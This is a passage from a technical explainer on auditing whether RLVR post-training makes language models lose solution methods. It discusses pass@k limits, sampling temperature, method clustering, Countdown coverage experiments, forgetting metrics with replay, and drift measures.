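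A model can appear to have improved at solving problems when it has only learned to format its answers correctly. ProRL had trained on the puzzle collection that Wu and colleagues used, so it had learned the expected format. The original model would write a palindrome as "k h g a g h k" and fail the check. Wu and colleagues cleaned up such answers before comparing the models.

Sampling settings matter as well. The studies by Wu, Chen and Zhou all used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. This temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales, so a token that was 10 times as likely as another becomes about 46 times as likely. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 95% and discards the rest.

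Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, with probabilities of 94% and 6% after the temperature adjustment. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps both. If training changes the probabilities to 96% and 4%, top-p discards the second, and no number of attempts will find it, even though the model has changed only slightly. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison at a higher temperature and without top-p before calling a solution lost.

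### Counting methods instead of answers

Pass@k also can't show that a model has lost one of two methods for solving the same problem. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives the example of a baker who planned to bake twice as many cookies as last year, made 15 more than planned, dropped 5 and had 110 left. One way to find last year's number is to work backwards: 110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, and 100 / 2 = 50. Another is to solve the equation 2x + 15 − 5 = 110.

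The original model worked backwards in 10 of 64 attempts. A model trained directly with RLVR never did so in 64 attempts, but pass@64 was 1 for both. This is similar to the earlier example of the fork in the corridor, except that the difference is in the solution method instead of the route.

To measure this on many problems, researchers group answers by method, often with another language model as the judge. *FlowBalance* (2026) tells the judge to ignore changes of notation, wording or arithmetic detail, but to separate coordinate geometry from classical geometry. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) asks for separate groups only when the overall strategies are completely distinct. As with cell size for a robot, finer categories produce a higher count of methods.

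The groups may not be clear-cut. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) describes clustering 2,000 reasoning texts from a logic task by their vocabulary. The best silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate, was 0.088, whereas well-separated clusters typically score above 0.5. The representation used for grouping can also change as the model trains. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) avoids this by using the original model's representation for every checkpoint, just as an auditor should freeze an image encoder.

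In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Yue and colleagues grouped answers by the short algebraic phrases they shared. For most training problems, the answers fell into two to four clusters. About 45% of these problems had at most two clusters, compared with 22% of problems the model had not trained on. An audit that used only training problems would therefore exaggerate how much the model's answers had narrowed on other problems. Since the clusters depend on shared phrases, some of the difference may be in wording rather than method.

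### Early branching points

To avoid the difficulties of clustering, Zhou and Li used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so they could measure the share of solutions that a checkpoint found in 320 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
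|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Whether this run gained or lost solutions depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. The final checkpoint solved more problems and found slightly more solutions than the original model, which seldom wrote an answer in a valid format. But it had lost two thirds of the solution coverage the model had at step 50. On the 58 problems that both the step 50 and final checkpoints solved, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286, so the model had lost alternative solutions even to problems it could still solve.

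Most of the change came before the first calculation. The researchers then supplied a first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. At step 275, this raised its rate of completing solutions from a chosen family (those with the same first number and operation) from 1.8% to 21.2%.

They also tested 28 families that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given the first step of a solution, the late checkpoint completed it 52.9% of the time and the earlier one 47.5%, a difference within sampling error. As in a restart test, the late checkpoint could still complete these solutions but no longer started them. However, Countdown solutions are very short, and Zhou and Li found that later steps cause more failures in longer problems.

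Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the share of solutions found only from 0.111 to 0.127 on a subset of 100 problems. Mixing some of the weights from step 50 into the final model raised the share to 0.152 without reducing pass@1.

The training data can cause narrowing even without reinforcement learning. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate correct paths through a branching graph. When the paths ran from start to target, the models had to choose a branch with nothing to indicate which was correct, and pass@k at high k rose and then fell. Coverage stayed nearly perfect when the same paths ran backwards from the target, which left no branch to choose.

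In another experiment, half the example solutions were in ordinary language and half in code. Coverage fell much less when every problem came with both kinds than when each came with only one. Nguyen and colleagues recovered part of the lost coverage by diversifying the opening tokens, without retraining the model. They conclude that the model had suppressed the other solutions rather than forgotten them.

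Narrowing is not inevitable either. Zhou and Li examined OLMo-3, which went through imitation and preference training before RLVR. Over these stages, its pass@1 rose from 0.447 to 0.613, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats. The final model still solved the cookie problem backwards in some attempts.

### Gains that do not last

An average can rise while the model gets worse at many individual problems. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate the two movements. Let m(q, t) be the success chance on problem q at checkpoint t, and m*(q, t) the best success chance on that problem at any checkpoint so far. Then

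attained gain = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)

unrecovered loss = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, t)

The change in pass@1 is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 50%, the attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 30 points, and the net improvement is 30 points.

Sampling noise inflates both figures, because the best of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. With ten checkpoints, 64 attempts at each and a constant success rate of 50%, the apparent loss is about 10 points. An auditor can avoid this bias by picking each problem's best checkpoint from one batch of attempts and measuring that checkpoint's success rate on another.

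Shen and colleagues first tested whether the order of the training data matters. They collected successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained new models to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. For one model on mathematics, the original order gave an unrecovered loss of 7.9 points and a pass@64 of 51.9%. The shuffled order gave 3.6 points and 59.4%. The answers were the same, so the order must have caused the difference. During reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, so the order depends on how the model changes.

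Shuffling requires answers that the model has not yet produced, so it can't be used during a live run. The researchers instead stored successful answers and trained on some of them again alongside new attempts. This replay resembles the rehearsal that protected game agents. The table gives the mathematics results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Standard training | With replay |
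|---|---|---|
| Attained gain, in points | 28.2 | 22.1 |
| Unrecovered loss, in points | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Final pass@1 | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Final pass@64 | 68.8% | 75.5% |

Standard training reached higher peaks on individual problems but lost most of what it had gained. Noise should affect both runs about equally, so it is unlikely to explain a 13-point difference in unrecovered loss. Replay raised pass@64 in all eight combinations of model and task, and reduced unrecovered loss in seven.

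The exception was Cryptarithm, a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. With standard training, the unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points because the model had learned little in the first place. Its pass@1 stalled at 31.8%, while replay reached 58.6%. As the model forgot how to solve training puzzles, GRPO had no correct answers to them left to reinforce. A low unrecovered loss is therefore a good result only if the attained gain is high.

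### Equal drift, unequal forgetting

Inferring how much a model has forgotten from how far its states have moved would take less work than measuring the forgetting directly. Nie tested this on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After training it on school mathematics in several ways, Nie sampled answers to a fixed set of prompts and compared the partial texts with those from the original model. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is near zero when two samples come from the same distribution. Retention is the share of the original model's score that the trained model kept on two tests of other knowledge.

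| Training | Drift | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Mild imitation of example answers | 0.0096 | 100% |
| Aggressive imitation of example answers | 0.0109 | 83% |
| Guidance from the aggressively trained model | 0.0109 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0110 | 99% |
| Guidance from the mildly trained model | 0.0147 | 98% |

The two models with a drift of 0.0109 retained very different amounts, and the model that drifted furthest forgot little. In the guided runs, the student began each answer itself and learned from the teacher's continuation. Nie suggests that such training does less damage because it changes the model's behaviour in states the model already visits.

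The experiment used one small model. Its drift measure compared the words in the texts rather than their meaning, so a better measure might predict forgetting more accurately. But any single distance leaves out the direction of the change. In the fork, checkpoint A goes left in half of its episodes. A checkpoint that goes left in 10% of episodes and one that goes left in 90% are equally far from A, but only the first has nearly stopped using the left corridor.
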